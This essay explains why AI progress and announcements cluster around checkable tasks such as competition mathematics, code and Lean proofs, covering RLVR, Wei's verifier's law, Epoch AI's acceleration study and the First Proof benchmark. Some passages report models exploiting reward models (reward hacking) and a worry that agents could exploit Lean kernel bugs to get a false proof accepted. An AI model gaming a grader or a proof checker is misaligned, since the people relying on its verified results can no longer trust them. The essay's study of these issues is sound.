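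In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues tested how far such training can go without people demonstrating how to reason. Their model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, had to write out its reasoning and then its answer. They scored the answer and the format, but not the quality of the reasoning. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the first report on the model, a rule compared the final answer to each mathematics problem with the key. For programming, DeepSeek used a compiler to check the code.

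During training, the model's average score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. Its answers were also hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, as one might expect when the score depends little on readability.

### Questions that teach nothing

If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every score equals the average and every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from the group, however much computing the attempts used. As training goes on, the model answers more questions correctly on all eight attempts, so fewer questions contribute. *DAPO* discards groups with identical scores and samples more questions until each batch is full of groups with both passes and failures. Adding this step to its other improvements raised the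 AIME score from 42 to 50 percent.

*Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) works out how many attempts a question needs, on average, before it has produced at least one pass and one failure. If each attempt passes with probability p, the number is

$$\frac{1}{p(1-p)}-1$$

This comes to 3 attempts for a question the model gets right half the time, about 20 at a success rate of 5 percent, and 100 at 1 percent. At 1 percent, 92 percent of groups of eight attempts contain no correct answer. So even with a perfect check, the model has to succeed occasionally before training starts, or the developer has to begin with easier questions.

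Groups with a single pass have a disproportionate effect when they occur. In a group of eight, a single pass gets an advantage of about +2.65, while two passes get +1.73 each. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias of GRPO, which gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or wrong.

This kind of training takes many attempts. *DAPO* uses 512 questions in each round, with 16 attempts at each question, for a total of 8,192. A computer can compare that many final answers with a key almost instantly. An expert who spent ten minutes on each attempt would need about 1,365 hours, or roughly eight months of full-time work, to grade one round.

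### Why the grader's errors matter

Where no automatic check exists, developers often use a reward model, a model trained to predict how good people would find an answer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain the usual approach. People compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to give each answer a score r such that the chance of people preferring answer 1 to answer 2 is

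$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

If one answer scores a point higher than another, about 73 percent of comparisons should favour it. The reward model can then grade new answers as quickly as a computer can run it. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using rules and compilers to grade mathematics and programming where possible, and a reward model to grade creative writing.

A reward model is fast enough for training, but it makes mistakes, which do the most damage when good answers are rare. Suppose 5 percent of attempts are good, and a grader accepts all of them but also 10 percent of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, it accepts 50 good ones and 95 bad ones, so only about a third of the rewarded attempts are good. If half of all attempts were good, about 91 percent of those the same grader accepted would be good. Difficult tasks, where developers most want improvement, therefore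 need the most accurate graders.

How much a grader's errors harm training depends on the kind of error. If the grader accepts bad answers at random, good answers still score higher on average, so training is slower but still moves in the right direction. If it accepts bad answers because they are long or sound confident, training will make answers longer and more confident-sounding. Liu and colleagues point out that a reward model can be accurate on average and still fail in this way, because training steers the model towards the answers that the reward model overrates. DeepSeek had seen models exploit its reward models like this, a form of reward hacking, so it did not use them to train R1-Zero's reasoning.

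Developers also try to keep automatic checks accurate. The same mathematical answer can be written in many ways, so a program that compares formulas may reject a correct one. For *DAPO*, a language model rewrote questions so that every answer became a whole number. If the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the new question asked for a + b + c. *DAPO* also at first penalised attempts that ran over the length limit, even if their reasoning was sound. Leaving those attempts out of the calculation raised the AIME score from 30 to 36 percent.

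*Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward methods, cites experiments that fit this account badly. In them, random and even incorrect rewards worked as well as correct ones for some models, such as Qwen2.5-Math. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the training probably brought out abilities those models already had. To show that the check caused a rise in a benchmark score after RLVR, researchers therefore also need to try a useless check for comparison.

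Reward models can also be very effective. After R1-Zero, DeepSeek built the more polished R1 in stages, and Guo and colleagues tested the model after each stage. The benchmarks AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard measure user preference, using another AI model to judge the answers.

| Stage of DeepSeek-R1 | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning on reasoning | 59.0 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
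| After reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| After further training on example answers of many kinds | 78.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| After reinforcement learning on reasoning and general tasks | 79.8 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

Reinforcement learning on reasoning raised the mathematics score by 15 points and had little effect on the preference scores. The last stage, which included a reward model for general tasks, raised the preference scores by 25 and 17 points. So training can improve scores on hard-to-check tasks, but it is uncertain how much better the answers were, since the reward model and the benchmarks' judges were all AI models and may have shared some biases.

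### Wei's "verifier's law"

The AI researcher Jason Wei turned the connection between checking and training into a general rule in his July 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Many tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but moments to check, and anyone can see whether a website like Instagram works, though building it took engineers years. Other tasks, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, are about as hard to check as to do.

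Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He adds that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. His five properties of easily checked tasks correspond closely to the mechanics of RLVR:

- Agreement on what a good solution is gives the training a definite target.
- Quick checks let the model learn from an attempt almost at once.
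- Checking many solutions at the same time makes thousands of attempts per round affordable.
- A close match between score and quality keeps training from reinforcing bad answers.
- A check that ranks solutions can find differences within a group that would all pass or all fail a simpler test.

Most benchmarks lack the last property, but Wei notes that averaging pass-or-fail results over many examples also gives a graded score. This score helps measure a model's progress, though a group in which every attempt fails still provides no training signal.

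Wei's law describes convincingly how training works, but it is rather loose as a law. Wei gives no unit for verifiability or ease of training, so nobody can test whether one is proportional to the other. And if an easily checked task remains unsolved, a defender of the law can always reply that it may not be solvable. His one prediction with a rough deadline is that, within the next few years, AI will solve any solvable problem that has all five properties.

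Checkability also can't explain why some checkable problems are much harder than others. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Lean could check a proof of any of the 68 problems, but the best model solved two.

### Search against a score

Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system that found a faster way to multiply matrices. It uses its check to search for a solution without retraining the language model. The model proposes changes to a program, a scorer runs each new version and gives it a numerical score, and the model then proposes changes to the best versions. This cycle can repeat for as long as the computing budget allows.

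One of its problems was to find the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides of length 1. A computer can check that none of the 11 overlap and calculate the size of the outer hexagon. The score is a length, so even a tiny improvement counts, and the search can build on it. The problem has all five of Wei's properties.

Researchers would normally worry about a system that fits itself so closely to one problem, because they want it to do well on new ones. Wei argues that this hardly matters here, because a solution to a single unsolved problem can be valuable in itself. A better arrangement of hexagons is a real discovery, but finding it doesn't make the language model better at anything else, which limits what we can conclude from it about AI in general.

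The same approach works on ordinary software. Willison describes how Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, used a coding agent to speed up Liquid, a widely used program for generating web pages. The agent ran about 120 experiments. A benchmark script measured the speed of each version, and 974 tests checked that it still worked. The final version ran 53 percent faster and made 61 percent fewer memory allocations. Willison attributes much of this improvement to the existing tests, which Liquid's developers had written for their own use. Few other professions already have so many checks available.

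### Karpathy's version, and what he added

In his November 2025 essay *Verifiability*, Karpathy argues that in the 1980s the best predictor of whether a computer would take over a task was whether someone could specify every step, as in typing or bookkeeping. Now, he argues, the best predictor is whether a computer can verify the result. If it can, a model can practise the task, as long as it can start again after each attempt, make many attempts efficiently, and receive an automatic reward for each. On tasks without these features, models have to improve through imitation or as a side effect of other training, and Karpathy expects progress to lag.

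His examples of verifiable tasks include the amount of time people spend watching videos, which Wei's list would exclude. A number that arrives quickly is enough to train on, whether or not it measures anything worthwhile, so people don't have to agree on what makes a video good.

By April 2026 Karpathy thought that verifiability explained only part of the pattern. In an interview published as Sequoia Capital's *Andrej Karpathy* (2026), he described a leading model that could reorganise a 100,000-line program, yet advised walking to a car wash 50 metres away to wash the car. The correct advice, to drive, would be trivial to check, so difficulty of checking can't explain the failure. Karpathy's revised explanation was that a task has to be verifiable and laboratories have to care about it for models to do well at it. He suspected that laboratories had left many automatically checkable tasks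 out of training because the tasks were not useful enough.

*Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026), which an AI model wrote from an interview with him and his earlier posts, gives a rough formula in which a spike in capability is the product of verifiability, training attention, data coverage and economic value. Because the factors are multiplied, a task with almost no training attention should show almost no spike, however easy it is to check. The formula has no units, and training attention presumably depends a good deal on economic value, so the factors are not independent. In a post about the interview, Karpathy (2026) wrote that he was still not fully satisfied with the explanation.

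He also said in the interview that almost everything can become verifiable to some extent. For writing, he suggested a council of AI judges. Using several judges can cancel out random errors, but adding more won't help if they all reward the same bad habit.

### Has progress sped up where answers are checkable?

If RLVR favours checkable tasks, progress on them should have sped up once developers began to use it heavily. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) examines four measures. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. The time horizon, from the evaluator METR, is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. The other two are an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning code.

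Epoch AI tested eight kinds of curve on each measure, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a fixed date. It fitted each curve to the earlier data and compared its forecasts with later results, mainly from the following six months. This guards against choosing a complicated curve just because it fits past data closely.

Progress had accelerated on three of the four measures. Two straight lines fitted these three best, one for reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fitted a given measure about equally well, so the exact rate is uncertain.

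WeirdML results showed no acceleration and were best fitted by a single straight line. Epoch AI suggests this may be because WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. The data also include only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a change reliably.

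This exception counts against the simple form of the verifier's law, because WeirdML is a checkable task. A computer runs the code and measures how accurately it classifies the test data. If checkability alone were enough, progress on WeirdML should have accelerated too. The result fits better with Karpathy's revised account, in which developers also have to train for the task, but with so little data it is only weak evidence for that account.

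The three measures that show acceleration are concentrated in programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI warns that harder-to-check work may not have sped up in the same way. The study is therefore a weak test of Wei's law, because it shows that progress on checkable tasks accelerated but has no measure of hard-to-check work for comparison.

The study also cannot isolate reinforcement learning as the cause, because around the same time developers began using much more computing for each answer and having models write out their reasoning. Epoch AI treats these changes as too closely linked to separate.

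The timing is also slightly off. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI dated a 90 percent acceleration in the ECI to April 2024 and a 40 percent acceleration in METR's time horizon to October. The first reasoning models in its data, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, came out that September, so the October date fits but the April date is five months too early. Models appear only every few weeks or months, so these dates are probably too imprecise for the mismatch to mean much.

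### Data, money and fast feedback

Programming and mathematics might have advanced quickly even without RLVR, because the internet is full of code and worked solutions. Willison quotes Karpathy as saying in October 2025 that coding agents were good at things that appear often online but kept misunderstanding an unusual program of his. Chess was just as easy to check when GPT-4's predecessor was trained, and Karpathy believes GPT-4 played much better largely because OpenAI had added a huge amount of chess data.

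But the amount of text can't be the whole explanation. *DeepSeekMath* trained a small model on 150 billion tokens of mathematical text that DeepSeek had collected, which raised its score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from 2.9 to 20.5 percent. Similar training on research papers left the score at around 3 percent. R1-Zero is stronger evidence, because its AIME score rose by 62 points during reinforcement learning, after its initial training on text had finished. Karpathy also thought that coding agents improved dramatically in December 2025, two months after his complaint, and the supply of code on the internet can hardly have changed much in that time.

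Data and checks seem to work together. A model that never answers correctly learns nothing from having its answers checked, and R1-Zero started out solving 15.6 percent of the AIME problems thanks to its earlier training. *DeepSeekMath* found that reinforcement learning made correct answers more common among a model's attempts, but did not increase the share of problems for which at least one of many attempts was correct. In that experiment, training made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. DeepSeek says this may be because it used only questions from an earlier stage of training and a simple method of sampling answers.

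Money is a more serious rival explanation, at least for programming. In an April 2026 post that Willison (2026) quotes, Karpathy says coding models have progressed rapidly because their results can be verified and because businesses pay well for the models, so developers assign the largest share of their staff to improving them. He gives no figures for staff or spending. The two reasons are also hard to separate, because a company will invest more in training for a task if it expects the training to work.

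DeepSeek and ByteDance both chose mathematics for their experiments, even though few businesses pay for competition answers or proofs. Easy checking explains that choice better than revenue does, but a company may also value the prestige or hope that mathematical training will help with other work.

Fast digital feedback is part of Wei's explanation. He argues that progress has been much faster in the digital world than in the physical world because developers can repeat each cycle of attempt and correction so quickly. Protein structures show how much this speed matters, because a computer can score a prediction only after a laboratory has measured the real structure. AlphaFold could learn from structures that biologists had spent decades measuring.

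## Why do laboratories measure and announce these results?

Laboratories would have good reasons to measure and publicise results in coding and formal mathematics even if their models were just as good at everything else. Outsiders can confirm these results without trusting the company, and grading them takes little effort. Proving a famous theorem also attracts more attention than an improvement in, say, tutoring would.

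### Results that outsiders can confirm

Readers need to trust a company much less when it releases a Lean proof than when it says its model gives wise advice, because anyone can download the proof file and run the check. Leech and colleagues link to a case where someone did this for the October result on the zeta function.

OpenAI's claims about its own research are much harder to confirm. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The claim may well be true, and it may matter more than most theorems, but the evidence is OpenAI's measurements of its own internal work, which nobody outside the company can repeat.

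Checking also exposes false claims. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to unsolved Erdős problems. The model had found solutions that mathematicians had already published. Weil's post is now gone, and eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* describes the backlash. Critics could settle the matter by looking up the papers, whereas a similar exaggeration about a model's skill as a manager could have gone uncorrected for much longer.

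### What it costs to grade an answer

Thirty mathematicians spent two days grading the 39 answers in First Proof's June 2026 round, or about one and a half person-days per answer. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, called grading AI solutions "kind of a painful, thankless task" in an interview with Howlett (2026), *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. Journal review is slower still, typically taking half a year or more per proof. Experts have to repeat the grading for each new model, whereas a test suite can grade one overnight.

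Automatic grading can still take a lot of work to set up. The mathematicians who contribute *FrontierMath*'s unsolved problems, for example, also develop the verifiers. On Epoch AI's podcast, Greg Burnham, who leads its benchmarking team, said the main bottleneck was thinking of suitable problems, which have to be unsolved, reasonably interesting, and have solutions that a program can verify. He admitted that these constraints were "somewhat unnatural".

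Programming largely avoids this bottleneck, because existing software can serve as the answer key. A lawyer's old letters can't be used this way, because a good new letter need not match any of them. In MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, a model receives a program's documentation and can run the program, but can't see its source code. It has to write a new program that behaves exactly the same, and a computer can compare the two programs' outputs. The developers can make the benchmark harder by choosing bigger programs, from ten lines up to millions. Wang and colleagues blamed this kind of convenience for the narrow range of agent benchmarks.

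### Prestige, customers and in-house research

A famous open problem already has a reputation when an AI company starts work on it. Willison quotes OpenAI as saying that its ten August problems "have seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Readers who can't follow the mathematics can still understand that experts had been stuck for that long. The eWeek headline gives the problem's age for the same effect.

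A problem's age is an imperfect guide to its importance, since some old problems are open mainly because few people have tried them. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) explains that the benchmark sorts its problems into tiers of significance based on mathematicians' opinions.

Sales are another reason to announce programming results. Computing and mathematics accounted for more than a third of the Claude conversations that Handa and colleagues studied, and Karpathy says businesses pay well for coding models. A high score on a programming benchmark therefore advertises the model to people likely to buy it. Sales explain the mathematics results less well. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* mentions a scheme that gives 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to the company's best ChatGPT models. Free access can be good marketing, but research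 mathematicians are a small market.

According to Scientific American, the OpenAI team behind the 2025 Olympiad result also chose mathematics to train a model to think on its own for hours. Three people decided to use the contest's problems for this a few months beforehand. They wanted the model to handle ambiguity and nuance too, which it would need for work outside mathematics.

Laboratories also want AI that speeds up their own research. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and two of a researcher's main activities are writing code and running experiments. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay. Across the research organisation, agents ran for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. A company that uses AI this much in its own research would want to measure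 the AI's programming ability closely even if it had no customers.

*Research acceleration* also acknowledges that convenience shapes such measurements. OpenAI can easily count the code its teams produce, but more code does not necessarily mean more progress. OpenAI thinks the rate at which agents complete researchers' tasks may be more useful but is harder to measure.

Familiarity probably matters too. People who build AI models can usually write a programming test themselves, and OpenAI has mathematicians on its staff. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* says the pace of progress surprised them. In other fields, benchmark makers often need outside help. The research firm SemiAnalysis worked with 14 specialised partners to produce the 206 tasks in its benchmark GDPx. But a rich laboratory can hire lawyers and doctors, so I expect familiarity to matter less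 than cost or prestige.

### Thirty solutions out of how many?

Selective reporting means publishing successes without the failures. Suppose a company announces that its model has solved 30 open problems. The model might have tried 1,000 problems and solved 3 percent, or tried 50 and solved 60 percent, and the announcement could read the same. If each attempt cost $2,000, a solution would cost about $67,000 on average in the first case and $3,300 in the second. A mathematician deciding whether to try the model on a new problem would want to know how many problems it had attempted.

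The number of tries at each problem matters too. If a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a problem on any one try, its chance of solving it at least once in four independent tries is

$$1-(1-0.1)^4\approx 0.34$$

Epoch AI runs each model four times on each of *FrontierMath*'s open problems and allows up to a million tokens of output per run. It states these conditions, so readers can take them into account when judging the results.

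OpenAI's announcements have varied in how much they disclose. In May 2026, when it announced a result on a question of Erdős about distances between points, the company said it had tested its model on "a collection of Erdős problems", without saying how many. In August it presented "a selection of ten results", again without giving the number of attempts. The cost is also unclear. Willison understood it to be less than $2,000 per problem, but the statement that Mowshowitz quotes gives roughly $2,000 as the total for finding solutions "to these problems". If that covers all ten, the average was about $200 per solution.

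OpenAI did say that it had tried about 4,000 problems for the October release, according to both The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) and TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). OpenAI counted about 234 full solutions, and including only those lowers the success rate from 9 to 6 percent.

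This was a clear improvement on August, though important details are still missing. Leech and colleagues found that OpenAI had published its prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the results. The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, but OpenAI says the zeta function result did not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues suspect it took far more computing.

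A success rate also depends on which problems are tested, so the drop from OpenAI's earlier 45 percent doesn't mean its model got worse.

In July 2025, just after the Olympiad, Terence Tao argued that what an AI system can do varies enormously with the resources and help it receives and with how people report the results. Students in the contest work alone with pen and paper under a strict time limit. Tao imagined a team leader who gave them several days, reworded the problems, let them search the internet and had all six work together. The leader might then hand in only the best solution, or quietly withdraw the team if none was good enough. Under these conditions, students who would normally miss a bronze medal might win gold. Tao therefore declined to comment on AI results from the contest unless the companies had disclosed their methods beforehand.

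Conditions differed that summer. Google DeepMind gave its model extra thinking time, solutions to earlier problems and general hints on Olympiad questions, according to a statement quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's result drew criticism because the company had said little about the model's design, training data or costs.

*About FrontierMath* describes the announced results as an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to research mathematics. One correct proof of an important theorem is enough to establish that, even if a thousand other attempts failed. But estimating how likely the model is to solve the next problem, or what that would cost, requires a count of the failures.

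### First Proof

The most reliable way to prevent selective reporting is to fix the list of problems before anyone tries them and publish every result. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) do this in *First Proof*, which released ten questions from their own mathematical research. They had solved each question but had never put the answers online, so no model could have learned them in training or found them by searching. They posted the answers in encrypted form and revealed them about a week later.

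The answers to the *First Proof* problems were proofs, so people had to judge them. The paper contrasts this with the original *FrontierMath* problems, whose answers are whole numbers or formulas that a computer can grade. It also notes that OpenAI funded *FrontierMath* and had access to some of its problems and solutions.

In *First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI judged at least five of its model's attempts likely to be correct. The list had ten questions, so readers could see what share OpenAI was claiming. But the participants had run their own tests, and nobody had verified how much people had helped the models.

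The June round was much stricter. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe how it worked:

1. Mathematicians submitted unpublished problems with proofs of at most eight pages. They recorded in advance how hard and how novel they thought each problem was, and agreed not to work for AI companies during the project.
2. The organisers tested candidate problems on several public models and discarded two whose answers followed easily from existing papers. None of these models solved any of the ten problems that remained.
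3. First Proof ran all four competing systems itself. Each had 24 hours and no human help.
4. Two or three specialists graded each answer without knowing which system had written it. An answer passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions, meaning repairs that a specialist could make without anyone having to check them.

Nature called it the first test to combine research-level problems, questions absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

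ProofCouncil, built by researchers at ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, did best. Howlett reports that it solved six or seven of the ten problems, depending on how one counts borderline answers. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved four or five on its own. ProofCouncil used the same model but could call on other models, including Claude and Gemini, when it failed to make progress.

The full record includes failures that a company could have left out of an announcement. No system made substantial progress on a geometry problem that had taken its author, Larry Guth, about two weeks of part-time work. One system did solve a probability problem that had taken three mathematicians four to five weeks, and its new approach impressed the referees. Many answers explained routine steps in careful detail but glossed over the hardest ones. Several solutions to another problem used phrasing and even labels from a paper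 by that problem's author without citing it.

In a further round in October, First Proof (2026) introduced negative scores for wrong answers, to encourage systems to submit nothing when they had no correct solution. ProofCouncil solved nine problems, up from seven in June, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven, up from five for OpenAI's earlier model. The costs below cover running the systems but not the referees' time.

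| System | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 7 of 10, for $3,200 | 9 of 10, for $1,888 |
| OpenAI's model alone | 5 of 10, for $117 | 7 of 10, for $36 |

The cost per solved problem fell from about $457 to $210 for ProofCouncil and from $23 to $5 for OpenAI's model. At least one of the five systems solved each problem. The system built on Kimi K3, a model anyone can download, cost about $2,000 and solved none. The next round is due in January 2027.

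Ten problems is a small sample, so a score of seven would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 35 to 93 percent even if the problems had been chosen at random. The organisers instead look for problems with short proofs and avoid those that follow easily from published work. The October problems were also new, so part of the improvement since June could come from an easier set.

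First Proof's requirement that models be public also creates a gap. Howlett writes that in the February pilot, companies' internal efforts did far better than their public models. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and its October results also came from an internal model, which First Proof can't test until OpenAI releases it. In June, OpenAI was the only company that agreed to the rules. By October, Anthropic had joined with a system that First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists as Siege.

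### Should tests follow the whole economy?

Laboratories have a good defence for announcing results in mathematics and code, since scientists are supposed to publish claims that others can confirm. A company that announced a breakthrough in teaching with no way to check it would deserve more criticism than one that released a proof. Gonzalez (2026), in *OpenAI’s mathematical breakthroughs roil the field*, reports experts' view that AI could revolutionise mathematics only if it supplies the proof along with the solution. I find this defence convincing for the choice of subject, but it does not excuse leaving out the failures, which a company could publish just as easily.

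SemiAnalysis defends a narrow focus for a different reason. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that it is a mistake to choose a benchmark's fields by their share of the economy or from O\*NET's list of occupations, as GDPval and similar benchmarks do. AI's effects are very uneven, and they expect them to become more so. For many tasks, the most capable models already cost more than the work justifies. They therefore argue that anyone tracking those models should test them in the fields where they will matter most.

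This is a reasonable way to track the best models, but less useful for finding out how AI will affect most workers. GDPx deliberately omits government and real estate, so it would not show whether a model had become good at a planning office's work. The choice of fields also relies on a forecast of where AI will matter, which could be wrong.

The argument also gives little support to the current emphasis on mathematics. GDPx covers 11 fields, including software engineering, cybersecurity and AI research as well as law, finance, biology and materials science, but not mathematics. Models still have plenty of room to improve in the fields it covers. The best model scored 12 percent when the benchmark came out in November 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra led with 19.3 percent later that month.

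## What does a passed check establish, and what does it leave out?

If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms in every case it covers. A test suite establishes less, because it tries a program on a limited number of inputs. Either way, someone still has to check that the statement or the tests match what people wanted.

### Proving the wrong theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem holds that no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is 3 or more. Suppose someone formalises it as

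$$\forall\, x,y,z,n\in\mathbb{N}:\quad n\ge 3 \;\Rightarrow\; x^n+y^n\neq z^n$$

Fermat's Last Theorem could be written in Lean as the statement that xⁿ + yⁿ ≠ zⁿ for all natural numbers x, y and z and every n greater than 2. This looks right, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, and the statement is false because both sides equal 0 when x, y and z are 0 and n is 3. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, uses this mistake as a warning. Lean accepts the statement as well formed, though it will reject any attempt to prove it. The counterexample gives a one-line proof of the statement's negation, so a careless author could announce a Lean-verified disproof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

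A mistake can also make a theorem too easy. Suppose the author remembers to require positive numbers but accidentally adds the condition z < x. Then zⁿ is smaller than xⁿ, so it can't equal xⁿ + yⁿ. Lean would accept this proof too, but it wouldn't help prove Fermat's theorem, because in any solution z would have to be larger than x.

An expert can spot either mistake in seconds, but other statements take far longer to read. Buzzard describes a proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous open problem, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Mathlib, Lean's main library. The AI company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. About 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions determine what that theorem means. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the "sporadic" groups, the exceptional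 cases in the classification.

He thinks the best evidence that Axiom's statement is correct is that Axiom's code proves it. The proof is some evidence, because if a definition described the wrong group, the list would probably have a gap, making the theorem false and impossible to prove. But a definition that was too broad would only weaken the theorem, and the proof would still pass.

OpenAI's October release included Lean code for 290 results, but Buzzard estimated that for about 38 of them, or 13 percent, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it always did. One of these papers presents a proof of Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary.

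A written proof can also differ from the formal one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that OpenAI's Lean proof for the Navier–Stokes equations does not correspond to its written proof, according to a summary of their paper in Torres (2026), *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. The theorem is still proved, because Lean checked a proof of it. But the check doesn't rule out an error in the written proof, which is the one people will try to learn from.

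### Checking 17 million lines

Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis avoids that mismatch, because he released it only as Lean code. Mathematicians had to check it without reading all of it.

The formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis was the easy part. Loeffler and Stoll's *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described one in Mathlib long before anyone had a proof to fit it to. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted that statement. Volunteers copied it into a separate file that depends only on Mathlib, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's library proves exactly that statement.

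Dozens of people also compiled the code. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports his own check on servers at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled and passed Lean's kernel, and the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written kernel checked the 1,484,729 declarations behind the theorems and found no errors.

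That left the possibility of a bug in Lean. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) had shown a nonsensical proof that appeared to pass because of a bug outside the kernel. An extra entry in the list of axioms revealed the problem, and the bug has since been fixed. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls a short spike that year in bugs found in the kernel itself, after AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI agent would exploit such a bug rather than write a real proof. Breitner had not seen any agent try this unless asked to.

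He responded by writing con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof, assuming the usual set theory is sound. The Lean and Mathlib communities ran it on the Riemann proof along with several other checkers. All of them would now have to miss an error for it to go undetected, which makes this proof much safer than a long proof that only human referees have read.

Torres recounts that on the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had already spent months on the draft. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil reported that several readers had found problems with the help of AI models.

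In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman objects that believing a theorem because Lean accepted it is basically an appeal to authority. He believes such theorems, but says he doesn't *know* they are true until he has studied the proofs. Mathematicians already rely on many published theorems whose proofs they have never read, so this weakness is not specific to Lean. But the objection does show that the check can't provide a reason for the theorem that a person can follow.

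### Credit and cost

A Lean proof is equally valid whoever thought of it, so it doesn't show who deserves the credit. In the Navier–Stokes dispute, for example, Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* reports that Tristan Buckmaster, who had worked on the problem with Alpöge, credited the key ideas to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. He also alleged that OpenAI focused on their method only after hearing about his progress with it.

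OpenAI acknowledges that a rumour, which it later connected to Buckmaster and Alpöge, prompted its effort. It denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before publication, but it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. Rechecking the proof would not settle this, because the evidence would have to come from records of training data and prompts.

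Lean can at least help establish when someone had a proof. In the Computational Complexity post *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow observes that mathematicians had begun using Lean as a time-stamp, claiming a theorem before writing it up in a form people could follow. Buckmaster held back one result because Lean had not finished checking it.

A proof file also doesn't show how much time and computation it took to find the proof. OpenAI says the group that solved Navier–Stokes had about 10,000 agents working at once. They found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started, and by then had sent 2.7 million messages and produced some 130 billion tokens of output.

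OpenAI gave no price for the Navier–Stokes tokens. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* estimates that Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem used about $300,000 worth of tokens, based on six billion tokens at the $50 per million output tokens that Anthropic charges customers. At the same rate, the Navier–Stokes tokens would cost $6.5 million. OpenAI's own costs were probably quite different, but the calculation gives a rough idea of the scale.

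The Fermat project also shows that a successful check may add very little mathematical knowledge. Buzzard, who has a £1 million grant to formalise the same theorem, was already 99.9 percent sure that Andrew Wiles's proof was correct. Anthropic's 13 million lines follow the early literature on that proof, and Buzzard said they add nothing to it. He was impressed that AI could formalise thousands of pages of mathematics in 11 days, but that is an achievement in formalisation, not number theory.

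### Theorems and understanding

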